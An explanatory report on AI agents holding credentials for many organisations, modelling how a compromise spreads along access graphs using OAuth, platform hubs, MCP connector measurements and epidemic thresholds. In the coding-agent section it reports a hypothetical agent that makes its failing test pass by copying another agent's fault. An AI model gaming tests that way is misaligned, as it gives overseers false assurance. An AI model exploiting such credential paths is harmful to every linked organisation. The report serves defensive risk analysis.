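# AI agents with access to many organisations and the risk of cascading failure

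## Agents, credentials and cascades: the basic terms

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as produce text. Some agents act inside several organisations. They read one company's mail, update another's customer records and place orders with a third, using passwords, keys and tokens that each company has granted. A cascading failure is a failure in one part of a connected system that brings down other parts, which may then bring down more. Power grids are the usual example. When one line fails, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, and some of those fail under the extra load. For agents with access to many organisations, the practical question is how many of those organisations would also fail if the agent broke down or an attacker took control of it, and what limits that number.

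### What an agent is and how it gets access

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), describes the loop in three steps. The model plans the next move, the surrounding software carries out an action with one of the available tools, and the outcome goes back to the model as new input, which starts the loop again. A program that sends a single prompt to a model and files the answer has no such loop, so the report does not count it as an agent. An agent's next action depends partly on whatever text the last one returned, including text written by strangers.

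According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a tool is often a thin wrapper around a service's existing programming interface, plus a description of what the tool does, such as sending an email or querying a database. The paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in. The leading way to connect models to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard whose original design had no authentication.

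A tool that uses someone's calendar needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act in a system. A credential's scope is the set of actions it permits. People used to give outside applications access by handing over their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), which specifies what is now the common standard for granting access, lists the problems with this. The application had to store the password, usually in readable form, and got far more access than it needed. The owner could shut out one application only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. A break-in at any one application exposed the password and all the data it protected.

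OAuth replaces the password with a token for that one application. Hardt's example is a printing service that needs a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. With an agent in place of the printing service and a work calendar in place of the photos, it goes like this:

1. The agent's software sends an employee to the calendar provider's login page, with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The employee logs in there, so the password never reaches the agent, and agrees or refuses.
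3. If the employee agrees, the provider sends back a single-use code. Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most.
4. The agent's software exchanges the code for an access token, a string that stands for a particular scope and lifetime. The provider can grant a narrower scope than the software asked for.
5. The software presents the token with each request, and the provider checks it before answering.

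Access tokens can be short-lived (the sample one in the specification lasts an hour), but the provider may also issue a refresh token, which the software can exchange for new access tokens without asking the employee again. The agent then has standing access, so if the employee clicks "agree" in March, it may still be reading the calendar in November. An agent can also get access without anyone clicking "agree". AWS's *AgentCore Identity terminology*, the glossary for Amazon's cloud service for agents, distinguishes grants that need a user's consent from machine-to-machine grants, where the agent authenticates directly to the other system.

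Many of these tokens are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a companion specification on bearer tokens, defines one as a token that anyone who has it can use without proving anything further. So a thief who copies the token has the agent's access until the token expires or someone cancels it. Revocation time is the time between a credential's misuse and its cancellation everywhere it works.

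Where tokens are stored therefore matters a lot. Often they are held by an agent platform, a company or service that runs agents and stores the credentials customers grant them. AWS keeps tokens in a "token vault", which it says releases a credential only to the agent and user that obtained it. That should stop a misbehaving agent from fetching another agent's tokens, but it probably does much less against someone who controls the vault.

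Practice often differs from the standard. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys (fixed strings that a program sends in place of a login), and that only 21.9% treat an agent as having its own identity. Shared keys bring back the old password problem, because nobody can cut off one agent without cutting off every other agent on the same key.

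### One organisation or several

An agent that works inside a single firm is the easy case, because the firm issues its credentials, can log what it does and can withdraw its access. South judges that OAuth already works well here, within a single trust domain (a boundary inside which everything uses the same systems for logins and permissions).

When an agent has standing access to five firms, each firm can cancel only its own token and may not know that the other four exist. South finds significant gaps in current frameworks once agents cross the boundaries between firms, and Otsuka and colleagues point to one of them. OAuth handles a single step of delegation well, from a person to an application, but it has no agreed way to follow a chain in which that application hands part of the job to a second agent, which hands part of it to a third.

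Reid and colleagues provide some evidence of how common the five-firm case is. They consulted a selection of Australian and other industry contacts and describe the market as of mid-2026. The two dominant patterns were in-house productivity agents and narrowly scoped agents for tasks such as customer queries. Firms rarely connected agents to each other on purpose. But the report also describes a growing trade in agents as a service, which may matter more because two firms that have never dealt with each other can end up two steps apart if both give access to the same supplier.

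### A worked example

A scheduling agent might hold tokens for the calendars and mail of five firms. The numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

The access graph is a network whose nodes are agents, platforms and organisations, and whose links are working credentials. The scheduling agent is a node with five links. A node with far more links than most is a hub.

If an attacker takes control of the agent, a firm counts as failed once the attacker can use the firm's own credentials for systems elsewhere. Access to the firm's mail does not guarantee this, because a mailbox might contain the login for a supplier's ordering system or no logins at all. The transmission probability, *q*, is the chance that failure at one end of a link reaches the other end. In this example, *q* is 0.4.

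In the first step, each of the agent's five links has a 0.4 chance of passing on the failure, so two firms fail on average. Suppose they are a law firm and a builder. The law firm holds credentials for a court filing service and a client's document store, and the builder holds credentials for a supplier and an accountant. These four new links add 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 failed nodes on average in the second step. After two steps, the expected number of failed nodes, including the agent, is 1 + 2 + 1.6 = 4.6.

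How far the cascade then spreads depends on the branching ratio, β, which is the average number of further nodes each failed node takes down early in the cascade. For organisations like the law firm and the builder, β is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so each step is on average smaller than the one before. The cascade size is the number (or share) of nodes that have failed when spreading stops. If every later organisation looks like these two, the average cascade size is 11 nodes, no matter how big the network is.

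If each firm has three onward credentials instead of two, β rises to 1.2. The steps are then 2, 2.4, 2.9, 3.5, and they keep growing until the attacker starts reaching organisations that have already failed. One extra credential per firm has turned an incident of about 11 nodes into one that can affect a fixed share of the network. The threshold is β = 1. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper, the Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove a result of this form for a random network of agents, where β is the average number of links per agent times *q*. They say that their parameters are also illustrative and that estimating the real ones is an unsolved problem.

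A cascade above the threshold can reach the entire network, but it may also die out early. In this example, there is about an 8% chance that all five of the agent's links hold and no firm fails. An incident can also be large when β is below 1. If the attacker starts from a platform with tokens for 500 firms, an average of 200 fail in the first step, and the total comes to about 1,000 nodes even with β at 0.8. The example also assumes that every link is equally risky and that every onward link leads to a new node. These assumptions would not hold for real firms with shared suppliers.

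### Three ways to fail together

The case of the law firm and the builder is an example of contagion, in which each node that fails can pass the failure on to others. Many organisations can also fail at once in two other ways, neither of which requires an attacker or a stolen token.

One is dependence failure, where a node stops because something it needs has stopped. If the platform that runs the scheduling agent goes offline for a day, all five firms lose their bookings, even though nobody has broken in. These failures can also form chains. If the builder cannot schedule its electricians, a shop that was waiting for them cannot open.

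The other is common-cause failure, where many nodes fail together because they share a component, without passing anything to each other. For example, fifty firms might use separate scheduling agents that share no credentials but run on the same model. If an update made the model confuse the day and the month in one date format, all fifty firms would book meetings on the wrong days that same morning. Reid and colleagues note that many running copies of one agent repeat a flaw identically, which has no real equivalent in a workforce of people who think independently.

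The last two can look alike, because a platform outage also hits many firms through something they share. A sensible distinction is that firms suffer a dependence failure when the shared thing stops, and a common-cause failure when every copy of it keeps running with a fault. Some real cases will not fit neatly into either category.

*Systemic Risk and the Financial System*, a textbook chapter, explores a "domino" model and a "tsunami" model of how trouble spreads in finance. The names fit contagion and common cause rather well.

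The distinction between the three matters because a measure against one can leave another untouched or make it worse. Segmentation means dividing a network into parts so that failure rarely or never passes between them. Nagaraj and Lee show that cutting a population of agents into equal, isolated segments confines an outbreak that starts at one point to a single segment. But if every segment runs the same model, the date bug still appears in all of them. Using several different models would help with the bug but not help a firm whose only booking platform is offline. A second, standby platform would help that firm, but it needs its own tokens for the firm's calendar and mail, which give an attacker new links to use. Cancelling all of the scheduling agent's tokens in an emergency stops the contagion but leaves five firms with no way to book a meeting.

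### What "systemic" means

The term "systemic risk" comes from financial regulation and has no single accepted definition, according to Croatian National Bank's *Systemic risks* (2024). The most widely cited wording comes from a report that the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board wrote for the G20, according to Central Banking's *Multilaterals define systemic importance*. The full text, reproduced in *Systemic Risk* by IADI, the international association of deposit insurers, defines it as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously hurt the real economy. The European Central Bank has a similar definition, quoted by the Croatian National Bank, which refers to instability so widespread that the financial system works badly and growth and welfare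 suffer.

Neither definition depends on the number of victims. Applied to other sectors, the term "systemic harm" means harm to the functioning of an economy or of a sector such as payments, hospitals or freight. An attacker who copies the calendars of ten thousand small firms has caused a very large cascade, but the harm is not systemic because the firms open as usual. If three companies that together clear most of a country's card payments go down for two days, the cascade size is only three, but the harm may well be systemic. That depends largely on whether anyone else can do the same job and how long the outage lasts.

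"Systemic" is easily confused with "systematic". Nagaraj and Lee use "systematic" for risk that a whole population shares, so that adding more members does not average it away, and "systemic" for risk to the system as a whole. The date bug is systematic, since a fifty-first firm with the same model would have it too. Whether it is also systemic depends on what the fifty-one firms do for everyone else. Nagaraj and Lee argue that for agents the two tend to occur together, because a shared model can expose a whole sector at once. That seems right for sectors where most firms have handed important work to agents on the same few models, but much less so where agents only book meetings.

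## How agents' credentials link organisations

### From credentials to pairs of firms

The access graph starts with two kinds of node, agent platforms and organisations. A platform is linked to an organisation if it stores a working credential for that organisation's systems. Suppose a scheduling platform stores credentials for a law firm, a builder and a dentist, and a bookkeeping platform stores credentials for the same dentist and a bakery. The graph then has six nodes and five links, none of which joins two organisations directly.

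The next step is to link any two organisations that share a platform. The law firm, the builder and the dentist form three pairs, and the dentist and the bakery form a fourth. A platform with access to *n* organisations creates *n*(*n*−1)/2 pairs, because each organisation can pair with *n*−1 others and this counts every pair twice. Five clients make 10 pairs, and 700 clients make 244,650. A single new client signing up would then add another 700. Clients agree only to use the platform, not to form these pairs, and they normally can't see them because they don't know who the other clients are.

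The dentist is a client of both platforms, so it also connects firms that have no platform in common. If two platforms have 700 and 300 clients and share only one client, that client connects 699 × 299 = 209,001 more pairs of firms.

Each of the 244,650 pairs is a route between two firms through the same platform. It doesn't mean that one firm can log in to the other's systems, so the law firm has no access to the builder's. If the platform keeps its clients' tokens properly apart, as AWS says its vault does, someone who takes over one client's agent gets no further. If an attacker gets the whole vault, the 700 firms exposed are a better measure of the risk than the number of pairs. The pair count is more useful for working out how many firms have a stake in the security of a firm they have never dealt with.

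This graph also differs in shape from the random network that Nagaraj and Lee use for their threshold. In their network, every two agents have the same chance of a link, so most agents have a fairly similar number of links. An access graph probably has a few platforms with hundreds or thousands of links and many firms with a handful each. Such hubs make it easier for a small failure to grow.

### Which way access runs, and for how long

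A credential gives access in one direction. The scheduling platform can change the builder's calendar, so an arrow runs from the platform to the builder. The builder's login to the platform is an arrow back, but it should open only the builder's own account. An attacker who starts at the platform can therefore move to every client, while one who starts at the builder must first find a fault in the platform. If the chance of getting from a client into the platform is 0.05, and from the platform to any one client is 0.4 (both numbers are invented), then the chance that a failure at the builder reaches the law firm, another client, is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. That is a twentieth of the chance from the platform itself.

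Credentials also differ in how much access they give. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes the main kinds of permission in Microsoft 365, the office suite. A delegated permission lets an application act for a signed-in user and reach only what that user can reach. An application permission needs no signed-in user and can cover every mailbox or file in the organisation, so it typically requires an administrator's approval. Permissions with similar names can differ in scope. "User.Read" gives access to one person's profile, while "User.Read.All" gives access to everyone's.

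Read-only access can expose private data when an agent can also write to other services. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) retells a case from Business Insider. Shane Mac, who runs a software company, gave a personal agent read-only access to his bank accounts and asked for a monthly report. He had connected his work Slack (a chat service) to another agent, and all his agents shared the same connections. The first report went to a company channel with nearly the same name as his private chat, and his colleagues saw his savings. It isn't enough to check each of an agent's credentials separately, because permission to read Mac's bank data and permission to write to his company's chat together created a path from his bank to his colleagues that he never intended.

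Access can also be standing or temporary. Otsuka and colleagues point out that OAuth assumes a person is present at the moment of consent, whereas agents often act long afterwards. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, need standing access. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes the company's description of a dot reading its user's connected apps in the background, looking for ways to help, when the user isn't working with it.

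A token that is valid for one hour a week exists about 0.6% of the time, so a thief who copies everything at a random moment will probably miss it, but an intruder who stays for a week will get it. Temporary access therefore helps most against quick break-ins, and a fair count of the links between organisations should include every credential that becomes valid during an intruder's likely stay.

### Links missing from the list of grants

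Some credentials that link organisations are stored as ordinary data and go unnoticed as links until an intruder finds them. *MATRA* (2026) models a case with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own computer. A solo developer sells an online booking system to other businesses and uses the agent for everyday jobs, mostly through a chat app. In principle, the agent needs little more than a key for its language model and a chat account. But its working folder also contains a settings file with the password for the live customer database and keys for outside services. Anyone who controls the agent can read that file and use it to reach the bookings and invoices of every business that uses the system. A graph based on the permissions the developer had granted would omit these links, which are the most dangerous ones. The scenario is hypothetical but follows OpenClaw's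 default configuration.

Connectors, by design, add links between organisations that customers may not notice. An MCP server is a connector, a program that offers tools to agents, and a remote one often belongs to a different company from the agent. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found that 81 connect onwards to another service with delegated access. A customer who connects an agent to one of these 81 servers creates two links, one from the agent to the connector's operator and another from the operator to the other service.

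### Layouts found in practice

In the simplest layout, one vendor's agents serve many firms, as in the star of 700 clients described above. Reid and colleagues name Microsoft Copilot Studio, Amazon Bedrock Agents and OpenAI Presence among the suppliers. OpenAI (2026) launched Presence in July for agents that use a customer's company systems and take approved actions in them. Suppliers often send engineers to the client to fit the agents to its systems. Those engineers may need their own accounts, which would add more links between the supplier and the client.

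A gateway is software that sits between a firm's programs and the outside services they use, including AI models, and stores the credentials for those services. According to *Weird Machine Compositors* (2026), more than 230,000 organisations use n8n, an automation tool that stores credentials for every system a firm connects, including AI providers. Where firms run their own copies, breaking into one copy yields only that firm's credentials, so the pair formula's result of about 26 billion pairs would be misleading. These firms still share the same software, and a flaw in n8n could expose many of them to separate break-ins. If a single company hosts the gateway for many customers, they are all linked through that company, as in a vendor's star.

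An employee's personal agent has far fewer links than a vendor's agent, perhaps to a work mailbox, a bank, a child's school and a second employer. But the company that runs the agent may hold tokens for millions of people, which would make the company itself a hub connecting their organisations. The employer is also in a weaker position than a vendor's client, since it may have no contract with that company and may not know that the link exists.

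Agents of different firms can also deal with each other directly, for example when a buyer's agent asks a supplier's agent for a quote. Neither needs a credential for the other firm's systems, so the access graph may show no link between them, even though each agent's messages affect what the other does. Reid and colleagues define a link more broadly, to include any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a shared document. They add that consumers' agents are starting to appear as "users" of firms' customer services. Firms' agents may therefore deal directly with customers' agents before they do so with suppliers' agents.

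### How personal agents get into workplaces

Personal agents went from a hobby to a mass product during 2026. Meta released Muse, xAI released Grok Bot, and OpenAI launched dots on 29 September. Each dot works from a separate computer in the cloud, browses the web and can link up with over 4,000 apps, as Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) lists the ways such agents reach work systems:

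- **Consent screens.** The agent asks for access to Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 or Slack, and the employee clicks "Allow". With Instinct, another of these agents, people link an account and then send instructions by text message.
- **Saved passwords.** The agent signs in through a browser with the employee's own password, and the work system sees what looks like the employee logging in.
- **Keys and personal access tokens.** The employee creates a long-lived credential and gives it to the agent.
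- **The employee's laptop.** OpenClaw can reach whatever the machine can see. Muse has had a Mac app since 18 September that reads files, notes, calendars and email with the user's permission, and users can also give it access to the full disk.

The article argues for managing agents through identity controls, and presenting their arrival as unstoppable helps that case. Its list is still useful, because what the employer can do depends heavily on the route. A consent screen creates a separate grant that an administrator can find and cancel, but a saved password does not, which leaves the employer with the shared-password problem that OAuth was meant to solve.

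It isn't clear how often the first route is open. Heaton, whose consultancy advises firms on such settings, writes that in most Microsoft 365 setups nothing stops an employee from clicking "Allow". Longo and colleagues report that Microsoft changed its recommended settings in mid-2025 so that an administrator has to approve outside applications first. Many firms may have kept older or looser settings, but neither source gives a figure.

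Employers are also starting to adopt these agents officially. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the company enabled dots by default on ChatGPT Enterprise on 2 December 2026. It also offers shared agents for teams, which OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes as able to act across dozens of tools. Employers should find these agents easier to see and switch off, but sharing an agent can expose confidential information. South gives the example of a finance chief's agent that answers questions in a chat channel. It may reveal salaries because it has the chief's permissions and no standard way to limit itself to what everyone in the channel may see. If the channel includes a supplier's staff, people in another organisation could see the salaries too.

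*The AI Agents People Use at Home Are Showing Up at Work* (Lorica, 2026) cites data from the security company Jazz showing that Muse touched corporate data at 6% of companies on its launch day and at 39% within six weeks. Dots reached 18% in two weeks. The companies are presumably ones that Jazz monitors, and Jazz benefits if the problem looks large. "Touched" may also include uploading a single file, which gives an agent much less access than a standing credential does.

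If the Muse figures did describe lasting links, the number of linked pairs would have grown much faster than the number of companies. Among 1,000 companies, a rise from 6% to 39% would take the number on the platform from 60 to 390, an increase of 6.5 times. The number of pairs sharing this one platform would rise about 43 times, from 1,770 to 75,855, or roughly 15% of all possible pairs.

### What researchers have counted

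The best count of outside applications at a single organisation comes from Longo and colleagues at the Politecnico di Torino, who appear to have no commercial interest in the result. In May 2025 they matched 285 applications in their university's Microsoft 365 system, which had more than 35,000 users, to descriptions and permissions. The count is hard to generalise from because it covers one university just before Microsoft changed its settings, and most of the applications are probably not agents. It also counts applications rather than grants, so an application that 5,000 people approved counts once.

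There seems to be no good measurement of the share of grants that nobody has ever reviewed, but Longo and colleagues show why it is often difficult to review an application before installing it. They collected more than 8,000 applications from Microsoft's stores and other sources, but could obtain both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. When they installed the same Wikipedia application in three places, only one showed any information about permissions. They compared each of the 1,069 applications with others that do a similar job and flagged 139 (13%) as having unusual permissions. Unusual permissions can be innocent, but an administrator could start by reviewing those applications.

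The evidence on personal accounts again comes from a vendor. *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks* (Gomez, 2026) summarises a report by Akamai, which sells security products. In that report, nearly half of workplace AI conversations used personal accounts, and nearly three-quarters of AI browser extensions asked for high or critical permissions. The first figure counts conversations rather than credentials, so it is better evidence of how little employers can see than of how many links they have to other organisations.

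Researchers have counted tool connectors more thoroughly, although the counts differ in what they include:

| Source | What they counted | Main result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote MCP servers, found with internet search tools | 40.55% had no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% used fixed keys or tokens | Servers inside private company networks are missing |

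*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) looked at public listings instead and found 8,401 valid projects across six markets, but more than half were abandoned or of little value. Listings therefore overstate how many connectors people use. The 40.55% in Zhou and colleagues' survey also probably overstates the danger, since most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations. However, one was a company's customer database, and anyone who connected could query over 5,000 records. Their finding about onward connections has a different bias, because it covers only the 119 servers they could register with automatically and test from outside. It leaves out 316 behind strict company access controls.

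*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) comes closer to measuring actual use. Stein, who works at the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 public tools published between November 2024 and February 2026, with download figures for a subset of 3,854 servers. Software-related tools accounted for 90% of downloads. Tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. If the same is true of the tools firms connect to their own systems, a typical link now lets an agent do more than it did in 2024. Stein could not observe whether anyone ran the tools after downloading them.

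Human approval might stop some misuse of these links. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that only 37.2% require approval before the agent runs a tool. Public code may not be representative of what companies run, and some companies will have added their own checks.

The evidence is weakest on concentration, which matters most for the shape of the graph. The usual figures measure popularity. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that OpenClaw had over 360,000 stars on GitHub by May 2026, but people can star a project without installing it. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of about 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet in late March. These run on separate machines, so they don't form one hub as 500,000 accounts on a single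 platform would.

Nobody appears to have published how many organisations' tokens each large agent platform holds, how far the platforms' client lists overlap, or how many further keys an intruder finds in a typical system. Together, these figures would show how far a break-in could spread between organisations. Some of the data must already exist, since each platform has records of its own clients, and Microsoft and Google can see which outside applications have been granted access to their customers' accounts, but no single firm can work out the answer from its own records.

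## How a compromise spreads along credentials

A complete map of the access graph would show only where a break-in could spread. How far it spreads also depends on the transmission probability, *q*, and on how the links are arranged. Epidemiologists and physicists have already worked out most of the mathematics, because the spread of disease through contact between people poses the same problem.

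### The threshold in a random network

The simplest case is a large network in which every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked and each node has *c* links on average. An intruder takes over one node at random and then crosses each link with probability *q*, independently of the others. Early in the cascade, each failed node causes β = *cq* further nodes to fail on average. In this type of network, a node reached through a link has one more link on average than a node picked at random. The intruder used one link to get in, which leaves an average of *c* links to other nodes.

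If β is below 1, the average cascade reaches 1 + β + β² + ... = 1/(1 − β) nodes. That is 2 nodes at β = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99.

Above 1, the sum has no limit, and a different argument gives the cascade size. Suppose a large outbreak reaches a share *S* of a network with *K* nodes. A given node escapes only if none of the others passes the failure to it. For any one of the others to do so, the outbreak must have reached it (probability *S*) and it must have a link to the node that the intruder can cross (probability β/*K*). The chance of escaping all of them is (1 − β*S*/*K*)^*K*, which gets closer and closer to e^(−β*S*) as the network grows. The share that escapes is also 1 − *S*, so

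*S* = 1 − e^(−β*S*).

This has no neat solution, but trying values of *S* until both sides agree gives the following:

| β | Share reached in a large outbreak (*S*) | Average share over all break-ins (*S*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The last column is lower because many break-ins stop spreading early, even above the threshold. In this network, the chance that a break-in at a random node becomes a large outbreak is also *S*. At β = 1.2, about 69% of break-ins stay small and the other 31% each reach about 31% of the network.

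Nagaraj and Lee prove this result for a population of AI agents as their Theorem 2.7. They assume that the compromise starts at one agent picked at random, that every link transmits independently with the same probability *q*, and that the links are random. The result holds in the limit of very large populations, so they treat it as a design heuristic for real ones. The mathematics comes from earlier work on epidemics and does not depend on the nodes being AI agents.

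Cascade size is very sensitive to *q* near the threshold. With ten links per node, a *q* of 0.09 gives an average cascade of ten nodes, while a *q* of 0.12 makes it possible to lose 31% of the network. Someone who knew only that *q* was about a tenth could not tell which to expect.

### Platforms and organisations

In an access graph, links run between platforms and organisations. *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications* (Newman, Strogatz and Watts, 2001) works out when a large part of a network with two types of node is connected, using film actors and their films as an example. *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* (Newman, 2002) adds a separate transmission probability for each direction, to model a disease that passes between men and women.

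The same method works for credentials. Suppose each organisation uses 5 platforms and each platform has 20 client organisations. An intruder inside a client has a 1% chance of breaking into any one of its platforms, and an intruder inside a platform has a 50% chance of breaking into any one of its clients. (All four numbers are invented.) Then:

1. An organisation that the intruder reached through one platform has 4 other platforms.
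2. The intruder breaks into 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 of them on average.
3. Each of those platforms has 19 other clients, and 19 × 0.5 = 9.5 of them fail.
4. So each failed organisation leads to 0.04 × 9.5 = 0.38 further failed organisations.

The calculation is β = 4 × 19 × 0.005 = 0.38, where 0.005 is the product of the two probabilities. Only this product matters for the threshold, so halving the chance of getting from client to platform helps as much as halving the chance of getting back. *Random Oxford Graphs* (2004) states the threshold for two-sided networks similarly, as a product of two averages that must exceed 1. It also notes that Newman and colleagues did not prove their version, because the physics journal they were publishing in did not require a proof.

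If each platform has 100 clients instead of 20, β becomes 4 × 99 × 0.005 = 1.98. The network crosses the threshold at 51 clients per platform. An individual organisation sees no change, because it still uses five platforms and its own security is as good as before.

The chance of a large outbreak also depends heavily on where the break-in starts. In the network with 100 clients per platform, solving the equations for each direction gives a large outbreak that reaches about 75% of organisations. A break-in at a random platform has about a 79% chance of becoming one, compared with only about 4% for a break-in at a random organisation, where the intruder must first get into a platform. The chance of a large outbreak and its size were equal in the simpler network, but they differ when links transmit better in one direction than the other. Hiraoka and Saramäki (2026) explain in *Disentangling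 epidemics and percolation* that the chance depends on how many nodes can reach the well-connected core of the network, while the size depends on how many nodes the core can reach.

Two clients of the same platform usually share it with the same other clients, so a graph that leaves out the platforms and links the pairs of organisations counted earlier is full of triangles. Newman and colleagues show that if the numbers of links vary randomly around an average of 5 platforms per organisation, about one in six chains of three organisations closes into a triangle, compared with almost none in an ordinary random network. Leaving out the platforms would be simpler, but a formula that treats every link as a way to reach a new organisation would then count many organisations twice.

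### What hubs do to the threshold

So far every platform has had the same number of clients, which is unrealistic. Suppose that in a large network 99 out of every 100 platforms have 10 clients and the other has 1,000. The average is still about 20 clients per platform, so β would be 0.38 if only the average mattered.

But an intruder who follows a credential doesn't arrive at an average platform. Out of every 1,990 links, 1,000 belong to the hub, so about half of all links lead to one. To get the average number of further clients, weight each platform by its number of links:

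(99 × 10 × 9 + 1,000 × 999) / 1,990 ≈ 506.

The figure would be 19 if clients were spread evenly. The uneven spread raises the branching ratio to 4 × 506 × 0.005, or about 10, although the number of credentials and the security of each one are unchanged.

The calculation assumes that a hub is as easy to break into as a small platform, but a company with 1,000 clients can probably afford better security than one with ten. In this example, the hubs would have to be about eleven times as hard to enter from a client as the calculation assumes for β to fall back to 1. That seems achievable for a well-run platform, but somebody has to check that the hubs meet this condition.

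A platform's size also matters less if a break-in exposes fewer of its clients. Newman considers a disease for which a person's chance of infecting each contact is inversely proportional to their number of contacts, and finds that no large outbreak is possible. A platform would behave like this if it separated its clients' tokens so well that a typical break-in exposed only about one client, however many it had. At the opposite extreme, a platform keeps all the tokens in a single vault, and one break-in exposes every client.

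### A measured case: agents that write code

Nobody seems to have calculated β for a real access graph. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) comes closest, with a study of coding agents. Its nodes are proposed changes to a software project's code, and faults spread between them, so the study doesn't involve credentials or intruders.

Two changes are "in contention" if they are open at the same time and modify the same file. In Russo's made-up example of how a fault could pass between them, one agent rewrites a billing function and accidentally leaves out the last day of each period. A second agent, working in the same file, finds that its own test fails and makes the test pass by leaving out the last day too. Undoing the first change no longer repairs the software, because the second change contains the same error. The transmission probability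 combines the chances that the second change is exposed to the fault, that it picks up the fault, and that nobody notices.

Russo started from a public dataset of agent-written changes and kept 33,105 of them, in 2,731 repositories (a repository is the shared store for a project's code). The changes date from December 2024 to July 2025. For each repository, the method was:

1. Count how many other changes each change contends with. Call this *k*.
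2. Work out κ, the average number of further changes that a fault can reach after it crosses one link. This is the mean of *k*² minus the mean of *k*, divided by the mean of *k*. It is the same sum that gave 506 for the platforms.
3. Take 1/κ as the "reference threshold". If faults cross links more often than this, they can keep spreading in a random network with the same values of *k*.

Across the whole dataset, a change contends with about 2.6 others on average, but a change reached by following a link contends with about 108 besides the one the link came from.

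Most repositories are at little risk on this measure. In 1,972 of them no changes contend, and in another 287 there is too little contention to define a threshold. Among the remaining 472, the median threshold is 56%, so in a typical one a fault would have to cross more than half of the links it met to spread. Busier repositories have lower thresholds, with a median of 7.5% among the 29 that have at least 100 changes. Thirteen repositories, which contain 42.5% of all the changes, have thresholds below 5%, and the lowest is 0.35%.

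One company's coding agent wrote 95.9% of the changes in those thirteen repositories, so the finding largely describes how people used one product. Russo warns against reading it as a ranking of reliability. The finding still holds fairly well when only shared code files count as links. Ten of the thirteen repositories, containing 41.2% of the changes, stay below 5%.

The study has two limits that matter for credentials. All of its links are inside single repositories, so it can't show whether anything passes from one organisation to another. It also measures opportunities for spread rather than actual spread. For example, someone who corrects a comment in a shared file creates a link that no fault will ever cross. Russo tried to estimate the transmission probability by planting faults in twenty pairs of past changes and replaying them, but none of the pairs gave a usable trial, because a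 replayed change is already fixed and can't respond to the fault.

Timing is another problem. A single change had up to 731 links, but no repository ever had more than 139 changes open at once, so these links built up over months. Faults also spread only forward in time. If change A overlaps with B, and B later overlaps with C, a fault in A might reach C, but a fault in C comes too late to affect A.

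The method does carry over, because κ can be calculated without knowing *q*. Microsoft, for example, could count the customers per outside application and the applications per customer, then work out how low the two transmission probabilities must be to keep β below 1.

### How well the model fits credentials

Real credentials violate most of the model's assumptions, some of them badly. *The epidemiology of lateral movement* (Powell, 2019) provides the clearest evidence on structure, by mapping a real Windows network inside one organisation. A link runs from one machine to another if an administrator's credential on the first gives access to the second. Once similar machines are merged, the map has 3,389 nodes and 8,747 links, an average of 2.6 outgoing links per node. Powell assumes that an intruder can always steal the credentials on a machine, so *q* is 1.

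In a random network with those numbers, which would be far above the threshold, an intruder would reach about 2,800 machines on average. In the real network, the average was 2.9. Two machines each had more than 1,850 links leading into them, but they can't have led on to many others, or the average would have been much higher. Using β = *cq* therefore overestimated the average reach by a factor of about a thousand. A hub that many credentials lead into does little to spread a compromise if few credentials lead out of it. An agent platform is different because it has access to all of its clients.

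The same study's results depend heavily on what counts as a link. When administrators log in to a machine, they often leave usable credentials in its memory until they log out or it restarts. Adding the traces of one week's logins raised the number of links from 8,747 to 547,334. These sessions were on only about 10% of the machines, but the people who had logged in had very wide access. The numbers are specific to this one network, as Powell says, but a map of standing grants between organisations could easily miss temporary credentials in the same way.

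The transmission probability is the least known part of the model. It differs from link to link, but Newman shows that the threshold depends only on the average if the differences are independent of each other and of the network's structure. Credentials that belong to the same organisation probably do not meet this condition. If a firm takes three weeks to notice a break-in, all of its tokens are open to misuse for those three weeks. Hiraoka and Saramäki describe a similar effect in epidemics, where a patient who stays infectious for longer is more likely to infect every contact, and conclude that real epidemics rarely meet the conditions for an exact match with the simple model.

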